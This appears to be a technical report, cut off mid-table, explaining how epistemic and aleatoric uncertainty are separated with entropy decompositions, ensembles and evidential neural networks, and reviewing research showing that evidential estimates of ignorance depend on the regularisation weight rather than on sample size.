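# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with evidential learning and conformal prediction

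## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and why tell them apart?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it. The names come from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice. Researchers try to estimate the two separately because they call for different responses. Evidential networks are one attempt to do this with little computation, in a single pass through one network. Researchers have combined them with conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate.

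Suppose a classifier labels medical scans as diseased or healthy, and it gives two scans the same 50 per cent probability of disease. The first scan is blurred. Specialists disagree about it, and similar scans in the training data were labelled diseased about as often as healthy, so training on another thousand of them would leave the probability at 50 per cent. A sharper scan could help, but if none is available, it is better for the system to abstain. The second scan is clear but shows a disease absent from the training data. A specialist who knows the disease would recognise it, and the classifier could learn it from labelled examples.

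Passing the blurred scan to a specialist gains little if the specialist sees the same picture. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a study of when a weak model should hand a case on, shows that routing is ineffective where much of the expected loss comes from noise that even a perfect predictor would face. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) describes an exception, in which a factory camera is placed so that it cannot distinguish a speck of dust from an impurity in the material. More labelled images would not help the model, but an inspector can take a new measurement by picking the part up and viewing it from another side.

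### A distribution over distributions

A single probability of 50 per cent cannot distinguish the two scans, so the model also has to output how uncertain that probability is. It can do this with a second-order distribution Q over the possible values of θ, where θ is a list of class probabilities, one for each possible outcome. The spread of Q is meant to represent ignorance. For the blurred scan, Q should be concentrated around 50 per cent. For the unknown disease, it should be spread widely, because the training data give no reason to prefer one value of θ to another. The software library *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which implements such methods, also supports credal sets, which are sets of candidate distributions considered possible.

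The standard way to get two numbers out of Q uses Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is: 0 for a certainty, 1 for the toss of a fair coin. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the formula before criticising it. With Y for the outcome,

H(Y) = E_Q[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

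total entropy = expected entropy (aleatoric) + mutual information (epistemic)

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average of all the candidate distributions in Q. The aleatoric part is the average of the candidates' individual entropies, which is the unpredictability that would remain, on average, if we knew the true θ. The epistemic part is the mutual information, which is the total minus the aleatoric part. It equals the average divergence of the candidates from their mean, so it is zero when they all agree. The rest of this report calls this division of the total "the split".

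Three beliefs about a coin show how the formula behaves.

| Belief about the coin | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Surely two-headed or two-tailed, equal odds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

For the fair coin, Q puts all its weight on θ = 0.5, so there is nothing left to learn and the whole bit is aleatoric. In the second row, Q puts half its weight on "always heads" and half on "always tails". The average is again 50/50, so the total is again one bit, but one toss would reveal which candidate is right. Each candidate is perfectly predictable, so the expected entropy is zero and the whole bit is epistemic.

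The dispute starts with the third row. A uniform Q is the usual way to represent complete ignorance of the coin's bias, yet it scores only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, far less than a belief that has ruled out all but two possibilities. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among the candidates more than it measures ignorance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that the wider literature also disagrees about the two-point belief. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement call the belief maximally uncertain, while those who count the models that are still possible call it almost minimally uncertain. A third group defines epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, so their answer depends on how much data lay nearby.

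Mutual information measures how much more predictable the outcome would become, on average, if we learned θ. That is arguably the right quantity for deciding whether to consult someone who knows more, even if it is a poor measure of how little data the model was trained on.

For numerical outcomes, such as a distance or a dose, variance can replace entropy. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) write the total variance of a prediction as the average of the candidate models' variances (aleatoric) plus the variance of the models' mean predictions (epistemic).

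### Bayesian networks and ensembles

An ordinary network gives one θ per input, so it provides no Q. A Bayesian neural network provides Q by replacing each fixed weight with a distribution over weights. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution, and each set of weights that remains plausible gives its own prediction. The exact update is intractable, so practitioners approximate it.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) helped make the two terms common in deep learning. Kendall and Gal estimated epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training. They left it on at prediction time, ran the same image through the network many times, and used the spread of the predictions as the epistemic estimate. For depth estimation, the network also learned to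 output a noise variance for each pixel, which supplied the aleatoric estimate with almost no extra computation. The network took 150 milliseconds per image, but drawing 50 samples for the epistemic estimate often made it about 50 times slower.

A simpler method is an ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately from different random starting weights and their predictions stand in for Q. If two members give a disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits as epistemic. The extra computation is mainly in training. Wimmer and colleagues note that this usually limits ensembles to between five and ten members, a very coarse sample of Q, and that the epistemic estimate suffers most. Avoiding this computation is a large part of the appeal of evidential networks.

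### Two tests of the estimates

Either method will produce an epistemic and an aleatoric estimate for any input, but the estimates may not measure those two kinds of uncertainty. The definitions suggest a way to check. As training data accumulate, the epistemic estimate should fall towards zero, and the aleatoric estimate should settle at the true noise level.

Kendall and Gal ran an early form of this check. They trained a network to estimate depth from single photographs, using a quarter, a half and then all of the Make3D dataset. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. On indoor photographs from a different dataset, the epistemic variance of the network trained on all of Make3D rose to 4.87, and its aleatoric variance hardly changed.

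Kendall and Gal's second experiment, on labelling the objects in street scenes, gave less consistent results. As the training set grew, the epistemic estimate fell again, but the aleatoric estimate rose from 0.106 to 0.156 and then fell to 0.111. On indoor scenes the aleatoric estimate more than doubled, to 0.264, although they describe aleatoric uncertainty as not increasing on unfamiliar data. They also had no true noise level to compare against, so they could check whether the aleatoric estimate was stable but not whether it was right.

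Wimmer and colleagues repeated the exercise with image classifiers, training them on 1 to 100 per cent of two standard datasets. Epistemic estimates generally fell as the training data grew, as they should. In three of four set-ups, the aleatoric estimates also started high and fell, and the researchers took this as a sign that such estimates are unreliable when data are scarce.

The uniform belief about the coin explains how this can happen. Before any tosses, it gives an aleatoric estimate of 0.72 bits, which is an average over every possible bias of the coin. The estimate must then fall to zero if the coin turns out to be two-headed, or rise to one bit if it turns out to be fair. A change in the aleatoric estimate early in training is therefore not a failure in itself. The estimate becomes misleading when it is read as a measurement of noise while the model still knows little, which is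 when the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters most.

### Is "irreducible" a fact about the world?

A common objection is that nothing in the outcome itself makes uncertainty irreducible. Henning again uses a coin as the example. If nobody measures how it is thrown, 50/50 is the best available prediction and the uncertainty is aleatoric. Once someone measures the throw, the landing can be predicted from physics, and any remaining uncertainty can be reduced by learning the physics. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of analysis. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. Haußmann and colleagues accept this for dice but not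 for radioactive decay. In standard quantum mechanics, the randomness of decay is a matter of physical law and no richer model removes it, though few applied problems come close to that limit.

The choice of model causes a similar difficulty. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error, however much data is added. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, and another that does not because a curve would. The definitions at the head of this section make it epistemic, because a better model could reduce it. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that modellers choose the labels themselves, and that the labels show only which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues think the two-way division is unsuited to chatbots,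 which can gain information mid-task by asking a follow-up question. They would still keep the terms, provided that anyone who uses them states a definition and a purpose.

The best reply to the objection is to accept that reducibility is relative and specify what it is relative to. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show that three things are enough: a loss function that scores the eventual decision, a method that turns data into predictions, and a policy for acquiring new data. The reducible part is then the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after gathering unlimited new data under that policy. The rest is irreducible. They would rather drop the older vocabulary, but their definition can equally well be used to keep it. On this view, the two terms in the entropy formula are only estimates of the reducible and irreducible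 parts from limited data, and they can be far off.

Whether the uncertainty about the blurred scan is reducible depends on which actions are available. If the hospital can only collect more labelled scans of the same quality, the uncertainty is irreducible. If it can also scan the patient again, much of that uncertainty may become reducible. This dependence is not a problem for a hospital that has to choose among those actions.

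More of the same training data may not reduce a model's uncertainty about a disease absent from that data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal example. Inputs come from two regions, but every training example comes from the first, where labels are fair coin flips. In the second region, a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal odds, fixes the label. The model therefore has one bit of uncertainty about labels in the second region, all of it mutual information and none of it aleatoric. A single label from the second region would remove this uncertainty, but no amount of data from the first would reduce it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric, epistemic that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic that only data from another source would reduce.

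In practice, the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is gradual. If a small share η of new cases come from the unfamiliar region, then n more cases barely reduce the epistemic uncertainty there until n approaches 1/η. For example, if a disease appears in one of every 10,000 scans, another 1,000 scans will, on average, barely reduce a classifier's epistemic uncertainty about it.

This narrows the first test: the epistemic estimate should fall towards zero as data relevant to the case arrive, but stay up when the new data are irrelevant. Young found that an ensemble's estimate can fall even when the new data are irrelevant. In a noisy version of the two-region problem, the true epistemic uncertainty was fixed at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the estimate from ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats during training. Every network had learned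 the same hedged prediction, because it minimises the average loss, so the disagreement that the estimate relies on almost disappeared.

Young's proof of this collapse applies when training has a single best predictor to converge on. When a linear model can fit the training data perfectly with many different weights, he shows that the disagreement depends instead on the scale of the random starting weights. Ordinary ensembles fall between these two cases.

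Recht (2026) argues more broadly, in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, a post from his graduate seminar on forecasting, that most sources of uncertainty are hard to quantify and that the probabilities behind error bars depend on a chain of modelling decisions nobody can verify. Stating the available actions makes the split well defined but does not verify those decisions. Verifying them requires experiments in which the true noise level and the gaps in the training data are known in advance.

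## How does an evidential network produce both estimates in one pass?

The last layer of an evidential network outputs the parameters of the second-order distribution Q, and short formulas turn those parameters into an epistemic and an aleatoric estimate without sampling. This takes one pass through a single network, whereas an ensemble must run several trained networks for every prediction and get Q from their disagreement. Ensemble members disagree where the training data is consistent with different predictions. The spread of an evidential network's Q is instead a learned output, so its size depends on the training loss.

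### From logits to evidence

The last layer of an ordinary classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. This division discards the overall size of the exponentiated scores, so making them all 100 times larger would not change the probabilities. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that ordinary training therefore leaves this size undetermined, although the size could express how much support a prediction has.

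Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, put the size to use. They replace softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive scores alone. The result for class k is its evidence e_k. The other quantities follow by arithmetic, with K for the number of classes:

α_k = e_k + 1, and S = α_1 + … + α_K

mean probability of class k = α_k / S

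belief mass of class k = e_k / S

vacuity = K / S

The α_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Its density at θ is proportional to θ_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × θ_K^(α_K − 1). When every α_k equals 1, the density is the same everywhere, and the Dirichlet is called flat. As S grows, the density concentrates around the mean.

We can read evidence as a count of imaginary observations. If someone starts from a flat Dirichlet and then sees labels for a given input, Bayes' rule adds one to α_k for each label of class k. The two-class case is like estimating a coin's bias, where the flat Dirichlet is a uniform belief about the bias and each toss adds one to the α for heads or tails. The network's e_k, however, is a learned function of the input rather than an actual count. It need not be a whole number, and it has no built-in link to the number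 of similar examples in the training data.

Belief mass and vacuity come from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which allows part of a belief to be assigned to the whole set of classes without dividing it among them. The belief masses and the vacuity always sum to one. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a ten-class network assigns evidence of 40 to one class and none to the rest. S is then 50, the belief mass of that class is 0.8, and the vacuity is 0.2.

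### Equal probabilities with and without evidence

Applied to a Dirichlet, the entropy formula has a closed form, which Malinin and Gales derive:

total = −Σ (α_k / S) ln(α_k / S)

aleatoric = ψ(S + 1) − Σ (α_k / S) ψ(α_k + 1)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number n, ψ(n + 1) equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant of about 0.577. The table applies the formulas to three possible outputs of a three-class network.

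| Evidence | Mean probabilities | Vacuity | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1/3 each | 1 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (30, 30, 30) | 1/3 each | 0.032 | 1.099 | 1.088 | 0.011 |
| (90, 0, 0) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.110 | 0.009 |

An ordinary classifier would output the same three probabilities for the first two rows. With three possible diagnoses instead of two, the scan of an unknown disease should produce the first row, and the blurred scan should produce the second. Vacuity and mutual information both differ clearly between the two rows.

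In the first row, vacuity is 1, its maximum, because the network has no evidence about anything, including noise. Yet under the entropy formula, 0.833 of the 1.099 nats count as aleatoric. The 0.833 is ψ(4) − ψ(2), or 1/2 + 1/3, and it comes from averaging entropy over a uniform belief, as in the coin example.

The discrepancy grows with the number of classes. With no evidence, the epistemic part never exceeds about 0.423 nats, while the total, ln K, grows without limit. For 1,000 classes, the total is 6.91 nats and the epistemic part is 0.42, so the formula gives an aleatoric share of 94 per cent, even though the network has no evidence and its vacuity is 1.

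Vacuity and mutual information are therefore different measures of ignorance, and a threshold chosen for one cannot be used for the other. Vacuity measures how little total support the network outputs, regardless of how that support is distributed, so it is the same in the second and third rows. Unlike mutual information, it is not a share of the total entropy.

Malinin and Gales consider a third measure, the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, which is highest when the Dirichlet is flat. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits and tested whether its uncertainty separated digits from characters of other alphabets. When they added strong noise to the images, mutual information failed to separate the two groups, but differential entropy still ranked an unfamiliar character above a digit 99.8 per cent of the time.

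### The squared-error loss and its penalty

Write p_k for the mean probability α_k / S, and let y_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For one training example, the loss that Sensoy and colleagues chose is

L = Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1) + λ KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The first two terms add up to the squared distance between θ and the correct answer, averaged over Q. The first is the error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of Q, which shrinks as S grows, so minimizing it favors more evidence. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance term is always smaller than the error term, and conclude that the loss prioritizes fitting the labels over reducing the variance.

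The third term is a penalty that pulls the network back towards the flat Dirichlet. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The parameters α̃ are the network's own, except that the true class's parameter is reset to 1, so only evidence for wrong classes adds to the penalty. The regularisation weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could push hard examples to the flat Dirichlet before the network had learned to classify them.

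The next table gives the loss for an example whose true class is the first of three, with λ at its final value of 1.

| Evidence | Error | Variance | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| (30, 30, 30) | 0.67 | 0.01 | 3.81 | 4.49 |
| (0, 30, 0) | 1.82 | 0.00 | 4.30 | 6.13 |

Evidence for the right class almost eliminates the loss. The same evidence for a wrong class gives about seven times the loss of no evidence, so a network that cannot classify an example gets a lower loss by withdrawing its evidence. The third row shows evidence of (30, 30, 30), the natural way to represent an input whose labels are evenly mixed. Its loss is 4.49 whichever label occurs, compared with 0.83 for no evidence. At full strength, the penalty therefore discourages the output that would mark an input as noisy.

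Sensoy and colleagues also derived two logarithmic losses, but they preferred the squared error because the logarithmic losses produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results in their experiments. All three losses are computed only on training examples, so whether the network gives low evidence on unfamiliar inputs depends on how it happens to generalise.

### Prior networks, belief matching and posterior networks

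Malinin and Gales deal with unfamiliar inputs by including some in training. Their prior network also outputs a Dirichlet. For ordinary examples, the loss measures the divergence between this output and a sharp Dirichlet centred near the correct class. For outliers, which are examples from outside the task, it measures the divergence between the output and the flat Dirichlet. The designer sets the sharpness by hand. Malinin and Gales used a target S of 1,000 for digits and 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their outliers were artificial digit-like images for the digits and photographs of other kinds of object for CIFAR-10. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the outliers, and later unfamiliar inputs may look nothing like them.

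Malinin and Gales call the uncertainty caused by unfamiliar inputs "distributional" and distinguish it from uncertainty about the network's weights. Both are epistemic, since suitable data could reduce either. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), describes a later correction to the loss. When an input's labels are mixed, the original divergence produces a target with a peak at each of several classes, which a single Dirichlet cannot match well. In 2019 Malinin and Gales reversed the order of the two distributions in the divergence, which gives a target with one peak.

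Belief matching needs no outliers. Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, treat each training label as a single observation that updates a prior Dirichlet, and they train the network to output the updated version. With y for the true class, their loss is

L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) + λ KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Belief matching penalises all evidence, including evidence for the true class. In the loss of Sensoy and colleagues, more evidence for the true class always helps, whereas belief matching has a best amount, which is exactly 1/λ for an input with one label. If λ is 1/90, the best output for an input of the first class is (90, 0, 0). *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derives the best output for mixed labels as well. It divides the same total among the classes in proportion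 to their frequency, so an even three-way mixture gives (30, 30, 30). Belief matching thus favours the desired outputs in the earlier table for clear and noisy inputs, though the total of 90 comes from λ and not from the amount of training data. The loss takes about as much computation as the usual softmax loss, and a developer can apply it to the logits of an existing network.

Posterior networks change how the network calculates evidence. Shen and colleagues explain the motive: evidence that comes straight from an output layer can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. The design introduced in *Posterior Network* (2020) ties evidence to a density estimate instead. An encoder first compresses the input into a short list of numbers z. For each class, a separate model called a normalising flow then estimates how densely the training examples of that class are packed around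 z. With N_k for the number of training examples of class k, the Dirichlet parameters are

α_k = 1 + N_k × p(z | class k)

Far from all the training examples, the densities should be close to zero, so the output returns to the flat Dirichlet. Between two classes, both densities may be substantial, which produces conflicting evidence. Of these designs, this one comes closest to counting similar examples. It still depends on the encoder, because an unfamiliar image will receive plenty of evidence if the encoder maps it into a crowded region. *Natural Posterior Network* (2021) uses a single flow for all classes and extends the design to numerical outcomes.

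The losses are more alike than their derivations suggest. Posterior networks reward the entropy of the Dirichlet, while belief matching penalises its divergence from the flat Dirichlet. Because the flat density is constant, this divergence equals the negative entropy plus a constant. Shen and colleagues prove that both losses are also equivalent to the later prior network's loss without its outlier term. The remaining differences are whether training includes outliers, which prior distribution and error model the methods assume, and whether evidence comes from an output layer or a density estimate.

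Another option is to train the evidential network to imitate an ensemble. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) notes that a prior network usually predicts about as accurately as a single ordinary network, and so less accurately than an ensemble, and that imitation can preserve both the ensemble's accuracy and its uncertainty estimates. The spread of Q then comes from actual disagreement among networks. Prediction still takes little compute, but this approach requires training the ensemble first.

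### Numerical outcomes

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the approach to numerical outcomes such as the distance to an object in a photograph. They assume that the outcome y follows a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown. Q is then a distribution over pairs of μ and σ², and they give it the Normal-Inverse-Gamma form:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

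μ ~ Normal(γ, σ²/ν)

For each outcome the network has four output units instead of one. The first, γ, is the predicted value. The second, ν, acts as the number of imaginary observations behind that value. The other two describe the noise: β sets its scale, and a larger α means a firmer estimate of it. (This α is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameters α_k.) The network keeps ν and β above 0 and α above 1. The estimates are then

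prediction = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

Haußmann and colleagues divide the total variance into the aleatoric variance, which is the expected value of σ², and the epistemic variance, which is the variance of μ. If a network estimates a distance with γ = 5 metres, ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 0.5, the aleatoric variance is 0.25 square metres, a standard deviation of 50 centimetres. The epistemic variance is 0.0625 square metres, a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. The epistemic variance is always the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so their ratio depends only on ν.

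To train the network, Amini and colleagues average over all values of μ and σ², which gives a distribution for y itself. It is a Student-t distribution centred on γ, with squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom. It resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, because the variance is itself uncertain. The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of this density at the observed outcome:

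L_NLL = ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log((y − γ)²ν + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½)), where Ω = 2β(1 + ν)

In this formula π is the usual constant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

A Student-t distribution has three parameters, but the network outputs four numbers, so the likelihood cannot determine all of them. If ν = 0.25 and β = 0.125 replace the values in the distance example, the Student-t distribution is exactly the same, but the two variances have changed places. The epistemic variance is now 0.25 and the aleatoric variance 0.0625. Only the second part of the loss, a penalty on evidence, can favour one of these splits over the other:

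L_R = |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

total loss = L_NLL + λ L_R

The penalty lowers ν and α where predictions miss. Amini and colleagues could not reuse the penalty from classification, because the divergence from a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Their substitute is zero only when a prediction is exactly right, which is rare when the outcome is noisy, so noise also lowers the evidence. One reviewer worried that this would confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. Amini and colleagues responded with a test on synthetic data whose noise was concentrated in the middle of the training range, and the two estimates separated. However, they measured the error in standard deviations for that test, whereas their earlier experiments had used the absolute error.

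The epistemic estimate depends heavily on the weight λ. In a small experiment, Amini and colleagues trained networks on noisy values of x³ for x between −4 and 4 and examined predictions for x between −6 and 6. As they reduced λ, the epistemic estimate outside the training range fell towards zero. A value of 0.01 worked well there, and they used 0.1 to estimate depth from photographs. They list tuning λ as one of the method's main limitations. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (2021) extends the method to several outcomes at once.

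### Cost and early results

The evidential depth network of Amini and colleagues needed much less computation than an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. It had 7.8 million weights and took about 3 milliseconds per image. An ensemble of five networks had 39 million weights and took 10 milliseconds, even with its members running in parallel, and dropout with 50 samples took 107 milliseconds. The evidential network's typical error was 0.024, compared with 0.023 for the ensemble and 0.032 for dropout, but these differences are small relative to the reported variation.

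Dropout had a smaller average error than the evidential network on six of nine standard regression datasets. The evidential network's likelihood score, which also takes the stated uncertainty into account, was the best or statistically tied for the best on all nine. Sensoy and colleagues' network likewise lost little accuracy in classification, labelling 99.3 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.1 to 99.5 per cent for the alternatives.

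Evidential networks also appealed because, in early tests, their uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1, an ordinary network labelled it a 2 with high probability between 60 and 100 degrees, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees. They also showed images of letters to networks trained on digits, and the evidential network's predictions were spread more evenly over the ten digits than those of dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Amini and colleagues trained their depth network on indoor scenes and tested it on outdoor driving scenes, where its uncertainty rose about as clearly as that of an ensemble or dropout.

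Ulmer and colleagues give a small example using measurements of three iris species. For a point far from all three groups, 50 ensemble members and 50 dropout samples still favoured two of the species, while an evidential network gave an almost flat Dirichlet. They add that this behaviour is an ideal, and that the usual way of training neural networks does not encourage it in evidential networks.

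The method spread quickly. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) cites applications to chest X-rays, cell image segmentation and name recognition in text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) reviews the method's many variants and uses.

The early successes support the split less strongly than they may appear to. To compare their network fairly with methods that have no vacuity, Sensoy and colleagues scored every method on letters by the entropy of its mean probabilities, which measures total uncertainty. Their result shows that total uncertainty rose on unfamiliar images, but not that the increase was in the network's epistemic estimate. Amini and colleagues acknowledged in their reply to reviewers that nothing guarantees a high epistemic estimate far from the training data, and they relied on experiments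 instead.

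## Does the evidential estimate of ignorance measure ignorance?

With the usual losses, the evidential estimate does not measure ignorance. An evidential network can often distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but the size of its epistemic estimate depends mostly on the regularisation weight λ and the course of training, and very little on how much relevant data the network was trained on. The clearest check is the sample-size test, since the epistemic estimate should fall towards zero as relevant training data accumulate.

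### Regression: data fix the total variance but not the split

In the regression network of Amini and colleagues, the likelihood cannot determine how the total uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts, because it depends on β and ν only through the expression β(1 + ν)/ν. The table shows two outputs with the same value of this expression, the same prediction γ, and α = 2.

| ν | β | β(1 + ν)/ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
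|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |

Data can show that the total variance is 2, but they give no reason to prefer one output over the other. The aleatoric share of that total is ν/(1 + ν), which can take any value between 0 and 1 without changing the predictions.

That leaves the split to the penalty on evidence, and Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that the penalty sets it badly. The penalty shrinks as ν shrinks, and β can shrink with ν to keep the likelihood the same. For any given prediction, the loss is therefore lowest as ν approaches zero. In that limit, all of the variance counts as epistemic, whatever the data.

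Trained networks still give plausible results, because training stops well before that point. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues repeated Amini and colleagues' x³ experiment with 1,000 training points and 50 networks, each from a different random start. The epistemic estimate was again high outside the training range.

Meinert and colleagues traced the pattern to the speed of learning. Where early predictions are far off, the penalty lowers ν quickly. This effect weakens as the predictions improve, so the errors in the first few passes through the data largely determine how small ν becomes. The epistemic estimate therefore reflects how quickly the network fitted each region. They concluded that only relative changes in the estimate are informative, not its numerical values.

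The aleatoric estimate was also wrong. It peaked at about 0.7, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the network had learned the noise level correctly, and the error arose only when the formulas divided the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The network's α settled near 2, which corresponds to about four imaginary observations of the noise, although the training set had 1,000 points.

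Meinert and colleagues propose using the width of the Student-t distribution as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as the epistemic one. They also divide each error in the penalty by that width, so that a region does not lose evidence merely because it is noisy. These changes improve the noise estimate, but the revised loss does not tie ν to the number of observations, so there is still no reason to expect the epistemic estimate to pass the sample-size test.

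### Classification: the ideal evidence does not depend on sample size

In belief matching, the ideal total evidence is 1/λ. Shen and colleagues derive this by averaging the loss over the labels that occur at an input x. With η_k(x) for the true probability of class k, the average is

E_Q[−Σ η_k log θ_k] + λ KL(Q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The sum in the first term is the logarithm of a product of powers of the θ_k, and a Dirichlet density is also a product of powers of the θ_k. The two terms therefore combine into a single divergence:

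λ KL(Q ‖ Dir(1 + η(x)/λ)) + constant

This is lowest when Q equals the Dirichlet on the right, so the ideal parameters are α_k = 1 + η_k(x)/λ. They depend on the true label probabilities and on λ, but not on the number of training examples. The next table shows the result for an input whose two labels are equally likely.

| λ | Ideal parameters | Vacuity | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
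| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 0.17 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.02 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | (5001, 5001) | 0.0002 | 0.693 | 0.00005 |

Each row is the same for a thousand training examples as for a million. Applying Bayes' rule to evenly split labels for this input would instead give a vacuity of 0.002 after a thousand labels and 0.000002 after a million. The aleatoric column should be 0.693 throughout, the entropy of a fair coin, but it also changes with λ.

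The ideal output doesn't depend on sample size because the loss is an average. Bayes' rule adds up the log-likelihoods of all n labels and counts the prior once, so the prior's weight relative to the average log-likelihood is 1/n. Evidential training averages over the labels and keeps the prior's weight at λ, however many labels there are. The ideal output is therefore the belief of someone who has seen exactly 1/λ labels for each input, even one that occurs only once in the training data.

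A developer could reduce λ as the training set grows, which would lower the average epistemic estimate. But the ideal evidence would rise equally for common and rare cases, so the estimate would still not measure how much the network had learned about a particular case.

The theorem covers belief matching, posterior networks and the later form of the prior network. It assumes that the network is flexible enough to reach the minimum and that training finds it. The theorem applies to posterior networks even though their formula multiplies a density by N_k, the number of training examples in class k, because training can adjust the density and the encoder until the product approaches the same target.

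Shen and colleagues also analyse a version of the squared-error loss that penalises all evidence. Its target is also independent of sample size but has no simple formula. The original loss of Sensoy and colleagues does not penalise evidence for the true class. This loss is also an average over examples, so its ideal output depends only on label frequencies and λ. For an input whose label never varies, the ideal output is unlimited evidence, even if that input appears only once in the training data.

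### Experiments on sample size and λ

Real networks might depart from the ideal in a helpful way, so Shen and colleagues ran the sample-size test by training evidential classifiers on training sets of different sizes and measuring the mean mutual information on held-out cases. On both real data and a synthetic problem with two-dimensional inputs, accuracy rose with more data while this epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. When they varied λ instead, the aleatoric estimate changed even though the label noise did not.

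They then tested whether the epistemic estimate could detect unfamiliar images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and used house numbers, clothes, small photographs of other objects, and corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar images. Detection generally improved as λ fell. At 0.0001, their default and the best setting for detection, the loss pushes the network towards 10,000 imaginary observations for each image. This is implausible as a count of evidence, because the training set had only about 4,000 real images per class.

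The next table gives results at each method's recommended settings. Detection is the chance that a random unfamiliar image has higher mutual information than a random familiar one, averaged over the four sets. Error ranking is the chance that a random misclassified image has higher total entropy than a random correctly classified one. Guessing would score 50 per cent on both. The distilled networks were trained to imitate a collection of other networks.

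| Network | Detection (%) | Error ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 94.3 | 90.1 |
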